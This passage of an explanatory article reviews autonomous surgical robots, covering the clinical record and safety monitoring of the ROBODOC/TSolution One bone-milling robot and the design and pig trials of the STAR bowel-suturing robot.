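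These stops can be fairly harmless. Dungy and Netravali cite a series of 97 hip operations from 1997 to 2002 in which the monitor paused the cutting five times. Each time, the team registered the bone again and the operation took slightly longer.

In a patent, Mittelstadt and Cohan proposed a way to avoid most of these interruptions. A jointed measuring arm attached to the bone measures the bone's position 10 to 100 times a second. The software ignores movements smaller than about half a millimetre or half a degree. For larger movements, it updates the registration while the robot keeps cutting, and it pauses the robot only if the movement is much larger, such as 10 mm or 10 degrees. The patent doesn't show that TSolution One works this way, and the FDA summaries describe only recovery after the bone has moved.

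According to the patent, a monitor that measures only shifts in position can also miss a slight twist. Where the surgeon attaches the monitor matters too, as a Korean team discovered after a hip replacement on a 73-year-old woman. Rhyu, Chun and colleagues (2012) report in *Unexpected fenestration of the lateral femoral cortex during robot-assisted THA* that calibration, registration and verification all went normally. Near the end of milling, the surgeons noticed a change in the sound. They stopped the robot and found that it had cut a hole about 1.5 cm by 8 cm through the outer wall of the thigh bone. The monitor had been less than 5 mm from the clamp that held the bone.

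The team then clamped a model thigh bone to the robot and moved the bone's far end until the robot stopped. They repeated the test with the monitor at six distances from the clamp.

| Distance of monitor from clamp | Movement before the robot stopped |
|---|---|
| 1 cm | 45.3 mm |
| 2 cm | 39.3 mm |
| 3 cm | 25.3 mm |
| 4 cm | 18.7 mm |
| 5 cm | 15.7 mm |
| 6 cm | 16.7 mm |

The likely explanation is that a clamped bone pivots near the clamp, so a monitor attached there hardly moves even when the far end swings by several centimetres. Rhyu and colleagues recommend placing the monitor at least 5 cm from the clamp, which they calculate would let the robot detect movements of more than 2 mm at the tip of the implant's stem. The manufacturer's technical guide contained no advice on this.

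The experiment shows that a working monitor can miss a large movement. It doesn't prove that movement caused the hole, because nobody measured how far the patient's bone had moved. The experiment's distances apply to a clamped thigh bone in a hip operation and would be different for a knee, where pins hold both bones close to the cuts.

### Tissue the robot can't detect

Liow and colleagues point out that TSolution One, like the earliest active robots, can't distinguish between types of tissue. The surgeon therefore has to move soft tissue out of the cutter's path or stop the robot.

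The other checks do little to protect soft tissue. A ligament can lie across the planned path even when the bone is still and the cutter is inside its permitted region. The force limit may not help either, because a fast burr could damage soft tissue without meeting much resistance.

### How TMINI differs

Think Surgical's handheld robot, TMINI, leaves the cutting to the surgeon. Like TSolution One, it uses a plan based on a CT scan and requires the surgeon to register the bones. *A novel handheld wireless robot for total knee arthroplasty* (Sah, Womack and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps. All five authors advise or work for the company. An overhead camera tracks the robot, and the surgeon attaches trackers to the thigh bone and shin bone. The robot then guides the surgeon's hand in placing two pins along each of three planes. The surgeon fixes cutting guides to the pins and cuts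 the bone with ordinary power tools.

In the operating room, the surgeon can also bend and straighten the knee, check the ligaments' balance and move the planned cuts before placing the pins. A registration error would still put the pins in the wrong place, but the surgeon can check the guide against the bone before making each cut.

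## What happened when bone-milling robots were used on patients?

Surgeons first used ROBODOC, the robot that became TSolution One, in 1992. About 10,000 people in Germany had operations with it before hospitals there stopped using it. Surgeons in South Korea and Singapore used it for knee replacements, and it later reached the US market under its new name.

Most studies have found that the robot cuts accurately, but their findings on complications vary much more. In a German hip trial, dislocations were several times as common after robotic surgery as after conventional surgery, while a US knee trial recorded none of the serious injuries it was designed to detect. The largest long-term trial found that knees replaced with the robot worked no better and lasted no longer than those replaced conventionally.

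### ROBODOC in Germany

ROBODOC was an adapted industrial robot made by the Californian company Integrated Surgical Systems. The FDA did not let the company market it in the United States, according to an article published by FIfF (2008), a German association of computer scientists. The company therefore sold it in countries that did not require FDA approval for the export. A trauma hospital in Frankfurt signed a contract to buy one in May 1994, and the German testing company TÜV Rheinland certified the robot the same year.

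In *Robodoc*, Caetano da Rosa (2007) describes how the German press initially celebrated the robot as an American innovation. Patients then complained about the effects of the operation. She puts the number of German patients at about 10,000 between 1994 and 2004.

Some doctors had doubts about ROBODOC well before its use ended. The university clinic in Halle began using it in June 1997, and three years later Birke (2000), in *ROBODOC*, asked whether it was the future of hip surgery or an unnecessary investment. In its *Tätigkeitsbericht* for 2003–2004, a decade after the first German operations, the medical advisory service of the German health insurers (MDS) still classed the method as being in clinical trials. Joachim Hassenpflug, head of orthopaedic surgery at the university hospital in Kiel, discussed in Orthopaedics Today International (2005) whether robots still had a place in orthopaedics.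 The following year, a dispute over one patient's nerve damage reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to ZWP online.

Curexo Technology, a later owner of the robot, renamed itself Think Surgical in September 2014 and renamed the robot TSolution One. The FDA cleared the robot under its new name in 2015 and again, for use on knees, in 2019.

### How accurate were the cuts?

The most detailed measurements come from the two laboratory studies of TSolution One described earlier. In their 2021 tests on 30 model knees, Cosendey and colleagues measured 12 types of error, six for each bone. Ten were typically below 0.8 mm or 0.8 degrees. The exceptions were the offset in the thigh bone cuts and a similar offset in the shin bone cuts, which were about 1.4 mm too far back.

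Of the three surgeons in that study, one had replaced knees independently for more than 15 years, one had done so for about five, and one was still in training. Their median errors differed by less than 0.8 mm and 0.5 degrees, so the robot cut about as accurately for the trainee as for the others. But they operated on model knees, which have no muscle, ligaments or cartilage, and a mistake could not harm a patient.

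The 2024 study by Cosendey and colleagues used ten cadaver legs and also measured where the implants ended up. Only 3 of 110 measurements of the cuts were off plan by more than 3 mm or 3 degrees, compared with 6 of 110 for the implants. The main problem with the implants was their forward or backward tilt, which was off by more than 3 degrees in a fifth of cases. This may be because an incision at the front of the knee makes the back of the joint hard to reach when the surgeon seats the implant.

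In patients, surgeons usually judge accuracy from the alignment of the whole leg. Liow and colleagues report that none of their patients in Singapore had a leg more than 3 degrees from the target alignment after robotic surgery, compared with 19.4% after conventional surgery. The joint line shifted by more than 5 mm in 3.2% of knees after robotic surgery and 20.6% after conventional surgery.

Results from Frankfurt look even better. Surgeons there performed the first 100 ROBODOC knee replacements from 2000 onwards, and *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* reports that 97 legs were within 0 degrees of the planned axis and the other three within 1 degree. Given the errors that Cosendey and colleagues measured on CT scans, so many perfect results probably reflect coarse measurement as well as good cutting.

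### Hip operations and dislocations

Bargar and colleagues published an early randomised trial of ROBODOC in 1998. According to *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes of robotic assisted versus conventional total hip*, a 2024 review, surgeons at three US centres operated on 134 hips in 120 patients, using the robot for 69 and conventional tools for 65. They followed the patients for two years. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* reports that the difference in repeat operations was not statistically significant.

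A German trial (Honl, Dierk and colleagues, 2003) had much worse results. It randomly assigned 154 patients to have the same type of hip implant fitted with ROBODOC or by hand. The robot failed in 13 of the 74 operations attempted with it, and surgeons finished those by hand. The comparison covers the other 61 robotic patients and the 80 assigned to manual surgery.

| Outcome | Robot | By hand |
|---|---|---|
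| Average length of operation | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Average sideways tilt of the stem | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Dislocations | 11 of 61 (18%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Repeat surgery for dislocation or severe limp | 8 of 61 (13%) | 0 of 78 |

Leaving out the 13 failed attempts weakens the comparison, because the robotic group no longer includes everyone randomly assigned to it. But the omission can't explain the robotic group's higher dislocation rate. Even if none of those 13 patients had a dislocation, the rate would be 11 in 74, or 15%, still about four times the rate in the conventional group.

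The robot placed the stems straighter and matched the leg lengths better, so crooked stems didn't cause the dislocations. Honl and colleagues blamed muscle damage. In all eight repeat operations, the surgeons found a ruptured tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle on the side of the hip. This muscle keeps the pelvis level when a person stands on one leg and helps hold the joint together, so damage to it can cause both a limp and a dislocation. The team only saw the tendons of patients who needed another operation, so the trial doesn't show how many others had the same injury.

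The robot may also have prevented some injuries. To fit a hip stem by hand, a surgeon hammers toothed rasps into the thigh bone, which can split it. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* describes a trial by Nishihara and colleagues in which the hand-rasped group had five such fractures, all in women. The difference from the robotic group was statistically significant. *Evidence for robots* reviews a trial of 71 patients in which severe embolic events, where material such as fat or marrow enters the bloodstream, were also less common with ROBODOC.

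### Why did the German patients do worse?

The surgical approach is one possible explanation. According to *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes of robotic assisted versus conventional total hip*, the surgeons in Honl's trial reached the joint from the front and side, a route close to the gluteus medius. Bargar's team went in from behind, which largely avoids that muscle.

But Honl's conventional patients had the same approach and only 4% of them had a dislocation, so the robot must have contributed too. A surgeon working by hand can tilt the rasp or shift the leg to get around a muscle. With ROBODOC, a clamp held the thigh bone still while the cutter followed a fixed path, and the robot couldn't detect soft tissue. Either the cutter or the force needed to hold the muscle out of its way could have caused the damage. Active robots need a lot of space at the knee as well, where *Robotic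 systems in total knee arthroplasty* reports that surgeons have to make a much larger incision to expose the bone for the arm.

CASPAR, a rival active robot, had similar results, which suggests that the problem wasn't specific to ROBODOC. Siebel and Käfer (2005), in *Klinisches Outcome nach Roboter-assistierter versus konventionell implantierter Hüftendoprothetik*, compared CASPAR with conventional surgery in 71 patients. Trendelenburg's sign, a drop of the pelvis when the patient stands on one leg, which indicates weak hip muscles, appeared in 61.1% of the robotic patients and 25.7% of the conventional patients.

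Inexperience is harder to assess. Only two surgeons took part in Honl's trial, so their habits could have had a large effect on the results. If inexperience were the main cause, dislocations should have become less common as the surgeons did more robotic operations. Comparing early and late patients could test this. Liow and colleagues found a learning effect on operating time in knee surgery, with the tourniquet staying on about 10 minutes longer in the first 15 operations. The trainee's good results on model knees don't settle the question either, because those knees had no muscle to protect.

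The most likely cause is therefore the combination of robot and approach, though inexperience may have contributed. The 18% dislocation rate comes from one hospital and one way of reaching the hip, and other surgeons using ROBODOC in Germany may have had better or worse results.

Later reviews that combine trials can hide this problem. *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy* pooled five trials of robotic and conventional hip replacement, with 541 patients, and found no significant difference in repeat operations. Of the 13 repeat operations in the robotic groups, five were for dislocation and three for a severe limp. Honl's trial also had eight, so these are probably the same patients. If so, the pooled result is weak evidence about the risk of using ROBODOC with Honl's approach, because it also includes trials that used other robots or approaches.

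More recent robots haven't clearly reduced dislocations compared with conventional surgery. In *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty*, published in 2026, 93% of delegates agreed that robotic hip replacement doesn't significantly reduce dislocations. They accepted that it can place implants more precisely, but noted that nobody has defined the ideal position for each patient and that dislocation has several causes.

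### Operations that surgeons finished by hand

How often surgeons abandon the robot and finish the operation by hand varies widely. *Robotic systems in total knee arthroplasty* gives a range of 1% to 22% across published knee studies. In Frankfurt, surgeons converted five of the first 100 ROBODOC knee replacements to manual surgery because of technical problems with the system. Honl's team had to convert 18% of its robotic hip operations.

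The 22% comes from a 2011 study by Chun and colleagues, who examined 100 consecutive planned operations. Surgeons aborted 22 of them, and all but one of these were knee replacements. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* shows when they stopped:

| Stage | Aborted operations |
|---|---|
| During planning | 2 |
| After anaesthesia, before the incision | 5 |
| After opening the joint, before milling | 5 |
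| After milling had begun | 10 |

The review also reports that the study included 62 knee replacements. If that is right, surgeons aborted about a third of the knee operations, so 22% understates the problem for knees.

The stage at which a robotic operation is abandoned matters a great deal to the patient. Abandoning it during planning means little more than lost time and an unnecessary CT scan. Once milling has begun, part of the bone is gone, and the surgeon has to fit conventional cutting guides to a surface that no longer has its natural shape. Chun and colleagues found that failures after milling had begun were the most common.

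Some patients' bones don't suit the robot. In mid-1998, the Frankfurt hospital switched to a version of ROBODOC that registered the hip without metal pins. *Robodoc at Berufsgenossenschaftliche Unfallklinik (BGU) Frankfurt* estimates that surgeons could use this version on 95% to 98% of patients. The surgeons excluded people with severe deformities after an injury and people who needed an earlier implant replaced.

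*Mid-to Long-Term Survival of Total Knee Arthroplasty in Hemophilic Arthropathy* shows what can happen without such exclusions. Haemophilia causes repeated bleeding into the joints, which can destroy the ends of the bones. Surgeons in this study abandoned ten robotic knee replacements. Registration failed in six because the bone was so deformed that the points the surgeon needed to touch no longer existed. In the other four, the tendon below the kneecap got in the way of the cutter.

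The figures from Singapore may rest on very few people. Besides the 10% abandonment rate, Liow and colleagues report that 3.2% of patients needed early repeat surgery because of technical errors after an aborted procedure. Another 3.2% needed surgery for an infection, and 6.5% had a blood clot in a calf vein, possibly because of how the leg was held. All these percentages fit a group of 31 patients, in which 3.2% is one person and 10% is three. The rates could easily have been half or twice as high in another group of that size.

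### Do the joints work better or last longer?

The strongest evidence on knees comes from a randomised trial by Kim and colleagues in South Korea, *Does Robotic-assisted TKA Result in Better Outcome Scores or Long-Term Survivorship* (2020). One surgeon operated on all the patients between 2002 and 2008, using ROBODOC for 700 and conventional methods for 706. The team chose patients aged 65 or younger to allow long follow-up, and examined 674 from each group after an average of 13 years.

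The groups had almost the same results. On a 100-point score for the condition of the knee, the robotic group averaged 93 and the conventional group 92. On a similar score for everyday function, they averaged 83 and 85. Implants had come loose in 2% of each group, and an estimated 98% in each were still in place and firmly fixed after 15 years. Because of the extra time and cost, Kim and colleagues advised against using the robot widely.

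Some of the published statistics don't fit together, however. The knees in the robotic group bent through 125 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and those in the conventional group through 128 degrees, with a standard deviation of 7. Each group had 724 knees, so the standard error of the difference is

√(6²/724 + 7²/724) ≈ 0.34 degrees.

A gap of 3 degrees is almost nine times as large and would practically never happen by chance. Yet the trial reports a p-value of 0.321, which means chance could easily explain the gap. At least one of these figures is probably wrong. Even so, the result doesn't support using the robot, because the difference is small and favours conventional surgery.

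The trial also can't show whether better alignment makes a knee last longer, because the robot didn't improve alignment. That may be because the surgeon was already very good at aligning knees by hand, and performed nearly 2,000 knee replacements in about six years, roughly half without the robot. A less practised surgeon might gain more from the robot. Implant survival also had little room to improve, since 98% of the conventional implants survived.

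A smaller Korean study reached the same conclusion. *Robot-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty Does Not Improve Long-Term Clinical and Radiologic Outcomes* compared 84 ROBODOC knees with 79 conventional knees after an average of nearly 11 years. The study was retrospective, so the groups may have differed before surgery, but its agreement with the randomised trial makes a large benefit unlikely.

Some results suggest a short-term benefit. Two years after surgery, the Singapore patients who had robotic operations scored better than the conventional group on general health, vitality and the effect of emotional problems on daily life, but their knee function wasn't significantly better. Among Honl's hip patients, the robotic group did better on one hip score at six months and on two at a year, but the advantage had disappeared by two years.

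Data on how long the implants last are especially scarce for active robots. *Survivorship in robotic total knee arthroplasty compared with conventional total knee arthroplasty*, a 2025 review, found that 98.3% of robotic implants and 97.9% of conventional ones were still in place after two years. Of the 13 studies, 12 used semi-active robots. The other, from Singapore, used ROBODOC and found a survival rate of 93.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.6% to 99.2%, so the true rate could be much worse than for conventional surgery or slightly better.

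Any benefit, even a small one, would have to justify the robot's price. Liow and colleagues put the cost of TSolution One at US$800,000 for their hospital, plus about US$1,500 per patient.

### The US trial of TSolution One

*Safe and effective use of active robotics for TKA* (Stulberg, Zadzilka and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial with 115 patients, after which the FDA cleared TSolution One for knees. The researchers followed the patients for at least six months and found none of the serious complications they had listed in advance, which included fractures, dislocations and damage to ligaments, nerves or blood vessels. The surgeons did leave a metal pin inside one patient's knee, an event not on the list, but the patient didn't need another operation.

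This is a much better safety record than in Honl's trial, but 115 patients are too few to rule out uncommon injuries. If a complication occurs in none of *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is roughly 3/*n*, which here is 3/115, or 2.6%. A complication that affects one patient in 50 would have had about a 10% chance of not appearing in the trial. The surgeons also excluded patients with severe obesity or badly deformed knees, who might be more likely to have problems.

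In 11.2% of the patients, the leg ended up more than 3 degrees away from the planned alignment. Hardly any cut was that far off in the laboratory, but the alignment of a leg depends on the cuts in both bones, how the surgeon seats the implants and the tension of the ligaments, so small errors can add up.

Stulberg and colleagues had no control group and instead compared their patients with published results of conventional surgery, in which 32% of legs were more than 3 degrees off. The robot did better in this comparison, but the patients, surgeons and measurement methods may all have differed. Think Surgical also paid for the trial, and Stulberg is a paid consultant to the company. A randomised trial with the same surgeons in both groups would give a more reliable answer.

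### Why incident reports don't give a complication rate

After clearing a device, the FDA collects reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. These reports can reveal failures that a small trial missed, such as a cutter that stops in the wrong place.

These reports can't show how often injuries happen, because the database doesn't record how many operations went well. Twenty reports of injured tendons would be alarming after 200 operations and much less so after 8,000. The number of reports is also an unreliable count of injuries, because hospitals may not report every injury, two people may report the same one, and publicity about a device can lead to a burst of reports about old cases. Nor does a report establish that the device caused the injury.

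The number of recalls is also a poor measure of the risk to a patient. A company may recall a robot because of a software error that has never hurt anyone, or correct thousands of machines because of one accident.

The harm in the German controversy is hard to measure for the same reasons. Caetano da Rosa puts the number of patients at about 10,000, but complaints and lawsuits aren't a reliable count of those the robot injured.

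### Is TSolution One still in use?

*Robotic Total Knee Arthroplasty*, a review from May 2024, lists seven robots then in use for knee replacement. TSolution One was the only active robot among them.

Think Surgical has recently focused on its handheld robot, TMINI. In February 2026, the company announced the first operations to combine TMINI with a knee implant from Stryker, the maker of Mako, and said it would continue to expand sales that year (THINK Surgical, 2026). The FDA cleared another version of TMINI in July (FDA, 2026).

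The company appears to be putting its commercial effort into a robot with less autonomy. It may still be selling TSolution One, though, and hospitals that own one could continue to use it even if sales have stopped.

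## How does STAR sew two ends of intestine together?

STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, plans its stitches during the operation. It measures the intestine during a pause between breaths, computes where the stitches should go, places one and measures again. A human operator approves the plan and corrects stitches that miss.

In *Smart Tissue Anastomosis Robot (STAR)* (2014), Leonard and colleagues built the first version, a proof of concept, by adding motors to a commercial keyhole suturing tool. The tool could then sew a row of stitches from commands based on camera images. A version for open surgery followed in 2016, and the keyhole version in 2022.

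### The 2016 version

Shademan, Decker and colleagues describe the open-surgery robot in *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016). The team brought the pig's bowel outside the body and held it still with fixtures, so the robot didn't have to allow for breathing.

Bowel is smooth and looks much the same all over, so a camera has few features to follow, and blood can hide them. The team therefore marked the tissue with dots of surgical glue containing indocyanine green, a dye that glows under near-infrared light. This light passes through blood and thin tissue better than visible light does. Each dot takes about 10 microlitres of the mixture, applied from a syringe, and hardens within seconds (Decker, Shademan and colleagues, 2017, *A Biocompatible Near-Infrared 3D Tracking System*).

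One camera captured the glowing dots in a 2D image. A second, plenoptic camera measured depth through an array of tiny lenses. Software matched the two images and took the median position of the 3D points around each dot's centre, so a few bad depth readings made little difference.

Decker and colleagues measured an average error of 1.61 mm when the markers moved at 1 mm per second, and 1.71 mm when artificial blood or tissue covered them. Breathing moves tissue faster, at about 3 to 10 mm per second. The measured error includes the computer's image-processing delay, which matters more as the tissue speeds up. Holding the bowel still avoided most of this problem.

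According to Optics & Photonics News' *Autonomous robot tackles soft tissue surgery*, the team programmed the robot with a consensus of the best surgical practices for joining bowel. The software then planned stitches along a line between markers. It offered only one plan and didn't check whether the tool would hit the tissue. The operator had to monitor every step of every stitch.

### The keyhole robot

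The 2022 robot has two KUKA LBR Med arms. One holds a motorised Endo 360, a commercial suturing tool with a jaw that encloses the tissue while a mechanism drives the needle through it. The other holds two cameras, one for the near-infrared markers and one for measuring the bowel's surface in 3D.

Both instruments enter through ports in the abdominal wall. The software makes the suturing tool pivot around its port, because sideways movement there would push against the pig's body. The camera system is about 3 cm across, too wide for an ordinary keyhole port, so it enters through a larger opening sealed with gel.

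The camera and suturing tool also get in each other's way. To measure the bowel, the robot withdraws the suturing tool and holds the camera 5 to 8 cm from the tissue. To sew, it moves the camera back 4 cm and brings the tool forward. Saeidi and colleagues want a camera that works from further away, which would save the time spent on these movements.

### Measuring the bowel with stripes of light

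The 3D camera uses *structured light*. A projector casts stripes on the bowel, and a camera records them from a slightly different angle. The stripes appear to bend where the surface rises or falls, and the software calculates depth from how far they bend.

To do this, the software must work out which part of the projected pattern each camera pixel is seeing. Brightness alone isn't enough, because dark tissue under a bright stripe can look the same as pale tissue under a dim one. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Demonstration of a laparoscopic structured-illumination three-dimensional imaging system*, describe how an earlier version of the camera solved this. The projector shows the same stripes four times and shifts them by a quarter of a stripe each time. If *I*₁, *I*₂, *I*₃ and *I*₄ are the brightnesses of one pixel in the four images, then its position *φ* within a stripe, expressed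 as an angle, satisfies

tan *φ* = (*I*₄ − *I*₂) / (*I*₁ − *I*₃)

The subtractions cancel any constant background light, and the division cancels the effect of how much light the tissue reflects.

The angle *φ* gives a pixel's position within a stripe but doesn't identify the stripe. The projector therefore repeats the process with patterns of 1, 4, 12 and 36 stripes. The single stripe gives an unambiguous but rough position. Each finer pattern makes the position more precise, and the software uses the pattern before it to determine which of the narrower stripes the pixel is in.

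Four shifts of four patterns make 16 images. Le and colleagues exposed each image for 20 to 40 milliseconds on tissue, so a complete measurement took about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. If the bowel moved in that time, the software would combine images of different shapes. On the 2022 test rig, each simulated breath lasted 4.3 seconds, and the tissue stayed still for 1.143 seconds of it. A measurement of similar length would fit in that pause if it started promptly.

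### Detecting the pause between breaths

A neural network classifies the bowel as moving or stopped. Its input is two images, each 128 by 128 pixels, computed from the near-infrared camera's output. One shows where the markers have been during the past 2 seconds, and the other shows which way they have moved.

Saeidi and colleagues trained the network on 9,294 labelled examples from keyhole operations on pigs. The bowel was moving with the breath in 4,317 of them and had stopped in the other 4,977. They used images from live animals because reflections and obstructions make those images harder to interpret, and they expected a network trained on them to do at least as well on artificial bowel.

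The simpler alternative compares the last two camera frames and treats the tissue as still when the difference falls below a threshold. But the right threshold depends on the markers' brightness and their distance from the camera, so one that works at 6.5 cm may fail at 3 cm or 10 cm.

For the phantom test, the team placed artificial bowel at three distances and in 11 orientations and recorded five breaths for each combination, for a total of 165 trials. The network passed a trial only if it correctly detected both the start and the end of the pause. It passed 151 of them, or about 92%. Its 90% accuracy on live pigs rests on 60 samples from four animals. With so few samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 95%, so its accuracy in pigs could be noticeably worse than on phantoms or slightly better.

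At an error rate of one in ten, the robot would average about two mistakes over an operation if it had to detect one pause for each of 20 stitches. Detecting a pause slightly late might do no harm, but mistaking movement for a pause could blur the 3D measurement or put the needle in the wrong place.

### Planning the stitches

Before the robot can start, a surgeon cuts through a loop of small bowel, brings the two open ends together and hangs them from temporary threads that pass through the abdominal wall. The team then puts markers on the corners of the tissue.

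The operator asks for a plan on a computer screen. Once the network detects a pause, the camera measures the surface, and the software locates the markers on it. For the back wall of the join, the software identifies the top, left and right markers and plans stitches between them in that order. For the front wall, it works from left to right.

The software produces two plans. In one, the stitches are 3 mm apart all the way along. The other adds stitches at the corners, where the shape of the bowel makes a leak-free join harder. The operator can choose between the plans but doesn't set the position of each stitch.

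The software also filters out noise and irregularities, and makes a new plan by itself if the image was too noisy. It then checks for collisions by placing a box the size of the suturing tool at each planned stitch on the 3D surface. It counts the measured points that the tool would hit, *c*, and the points that would fit properly inside its jaw, *f*. If

*c* / *f* > 0.8

the software warns the operator that the tool may hit the tissue or misplace the stitch. With 100 points inside the jaw, for example, the warning would appear once more than 80 others were in the way. The threshold is a ratio of points, so a warning doesn't mean that the chance of a collision is 80%. After a warning, the operator can ask for a new plan.

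### Placing and tightening a stitch

When the operator approves a plan, the robot switches to its sewing position and records where the markers are. It then has to reach the bowel while the bowel isn't moving.

Suppose that one breath lasts *T* seconds, the tool is at distance *d* from the stitch and its average speed is *v*. The journey takes *d*/*v* seconds, so to arrive at the end of breath number *n* the tool must leave at time

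*t* = *nT* − *d*/*v*

The software chooses the smallest *n* for which this time hasn't already passed. If each breath lasts 4.3 seconds and the tool has to travel 40 mm at 10 mm per second, the trip takes 4 seconds. The tool would have to leave at 0.3 seconds to arrive at the end of the first breath. If it isn't ready until 1 second, it waits until 4.6 seconds and arrives at the end of the second breath, at 8.6 seconds. The formula assumes that every breath takes the same time.

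Once the tissue is inside the tool's jaw, the robot fires the needle at the end of the next breath. The needle takes 0.5 seconds to go through, less than half of the pause in breathing. A human assistant then moves the loose thread out of the way, and the robot pulls the stitch tight.

The keyhole robot can't measure how hard it is pulling on the thread. The 2016 version had very precise force sensing, according to MIT Technology Review (2016), but it worked in the open. In keyhole surgery the port also pushes on the tool, and the robot's only force sensor is on the arm, outside the body. Saeidi and colleagues explain that this sensor provides six measurements, but even after the software subtracts the tool's estimated weight, there are at least seven unknowns: two forces and two twisting forces at the port, and three forces at the tip. Six measurements aren't enough to separate the pull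 on the thread from the push of the port. The team plans to put a sensor near the tip.

### When the bowel has moved more than 3 mm

To apply the 3 mm rule, the robot waits for the end of the next breath after each stitch and takes another near-infrared image. The software compares the markers' positions with those in the image taken just before the plan's first stitch. If any marker has moved too far, the software suggests a new plan. Otherwise it reports to the operator that the old one is still usable.

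Saeidi and colleagues chose 3 mm because a larger shift would exceed half of the tool's jaw and put the next stitch out of position. STAR compares each image with the original, so small movements add up. If each stitch pulled a marker 1 mm in the same direction, the fourth would take it past the limit.

If the tissue moves by less than the limit, the software doesn't shift the remaining stitches to follow it. After a movement of 2.9 mm, the robot would therefore aim almost a whole stitch spacing away from the planned points on the tissue. The check also covers only the markers, so bowel that bulged or folded between two of them could spoil the plan without triggering the warning.

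### What people still did

STAR takes only the sewing out of the surgeon's hands, although Children's National's *Supervised autonomous in vivo robotic surgery on soft tissues is feasible* (2016) describes it as removing the surgeon's hands from the procedure. Even with the 2022 version, a surgeon opened access to the bowel and cut it. The surgeon also had to position the bowel within the small region that the robot's camera and tool could reach.

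The operator also had to notice missed stitches. The tool has no sensor to detect whether both layers of bowel are inside its jaw, so the needle could pass through only one. When this happened, or when a stitch landed in the wrong place, the operator stopped the robot, adjusted its position slightly on the screen and repeated the stitch. The operator worked from a two-dimensional view, which the team considered sufficient for supervision.

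The robot had less autonomy in the live pigs than on artificial bowel because the team took precautions to protect the animals. The operator fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch and approved each firing of the needle. The team also reduced the number of plan options and replanning steps, and made the robot move more slowly.

In their 2021 preprint, Saeidi and colleagues graded the robot at level 3. The published paper instead calls its method "enhanced autonomous", although the operator's role in choosing plans and correcting stitches had not changed.

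### Programmed and learned parts

In the 2022 operations, the robot used machine learning only to detect the pause between breaths. It did everything else by following rules that engineers had written.

| Job | Who or what did it | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Cut and hang the bowel, place the markers | Surgical team | By hand |
| Find the markers | Software | Programmed |
| Detect the pause between breaths | Neural network | Learned from 9,294 examples |
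| Measure the surface and plan the stitches | Software | Programmed |
| Predict collisions | Software | Programmed, with a threshold of 80% |
| Choose a plan | Operator | On screen |
| Place and tighten the stitch | Robot | Programmed sequence |
| Clear loose thread | Assistant | By hand |
| Check whether the bowel has moved | Software | Programmed, with a limit of 3 mm |
| Start a new plan | Operator | On screen |
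| Notice and correct a missed stitch | Operator | On screen |

The network's behaviour is harder to predict than that of the programmed parts, but it only helps determine when the robot measures and moves, not where the stitches go. Machine learning has a much larger role in robots that learn the sewing movements from human demonstrations.

### Finding the bowel without markers

The team also trained a second learned system that could eventually replace the markers, but it didn't guide any stitches in the 2022 study. Saeidi and colleagues wanted to get rid of the markers partly because regulators are unlikely to approve them easily for long-term use inside patients. The team also told Robohub that planning without markers would be simpler and would help a surgeon and a robot work together.

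The system uses two neural networks in sequence. The first labels which pixels of an ordinary camera image belong to the bowel. The second uses the image and those labels to estimate where the four corners of the tissue are. The software then keeps only the largest connected area of bowel and discards any corners outside it. In 3 of the 25 test images, this last step removed false corners that the networks had found in the background.

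On the test images, the estimated corners were 2.6 pixels from the correct positions on average, well within the team's allowable error of 11.3 pixels, the average radius of a corner. But all the images came from one 45-second video of a piece of artificial bowel. The team took 50 frames, one every 0.9 seconds, and used the odd-numbered frames for training and the even-numbered ones for testing, so almost every test frame fell between two training frames, less than a second from each.

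The team moved the bowel quickly during filming so that the frames would show it in many positions, but every frame showed the same bowel through the same camera. The test shows that the networks can find the corners of tissue they have already seen in other positions. It provides almost no evidence about how they would perform on a different piece of bowel, and even less about a living one with blood on it.

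Kam, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure*, used a later version of STAR to close the vaginal cuff, the top of the vagina, which surgeons sew shut after removing the uterus. This version tracks the tissue without markers, using DeepLabCut, a neural-network program for tracking points in video. Its planning software also looks for the arrangement of stitches that minimizes contact between the tool and the tissue, whereas the 2022 version only warned the operator about likely collisions.

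## How well did STAR sew, and how much of the work was its own?

On artificial bowel, STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than expert surgeons did and needed fewer second attempts. But in live pigs, two of its four joins leaked at low pressure, and the operator had to correct about a third of the stitches. In both settings, it was slower than the fastest alternative.

### The 2016 comparison with surgeons

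The team tested the open-surgery version of STAR on five samples of pig bowel and then on four live pigs, according to TechNewsLit. Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016) reports that five surgeons did the same work by open surgery, keyhole surgery and teleoperated robot. The researchers compared how evenly the stitches were spaced, the pressure at which the join leaked, how often the needle had to come out again, how long the work took and how much the join narrowed the bowel.

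STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than the surgeons did. Its joins withstood nearly twice as much pressure as hand-sewn ones before leaking, according to Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine*. Its needle error rate didn't differ significantly from the surgeons'. All four pigs survived without complications.

STAR took 35 to 57 minutes in the pigs, much longer than the 8 minutes a surgeon took by hand. The manual operation is the fairer comparison because the 2016 robot did open surgery, though Children's National pointed out that keyhole joins in hospitals take 30 to 90 minutes.

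Blake Hannaford, a surgical roboticist at the University of Washington, told Strickland in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that joining bowel didn't justify such elaborate equipment, because surgeons often do it in seconds with staplers. The STAR team replied that it had chosen the task only to prove that an autonomous robot could handle soft tissue.

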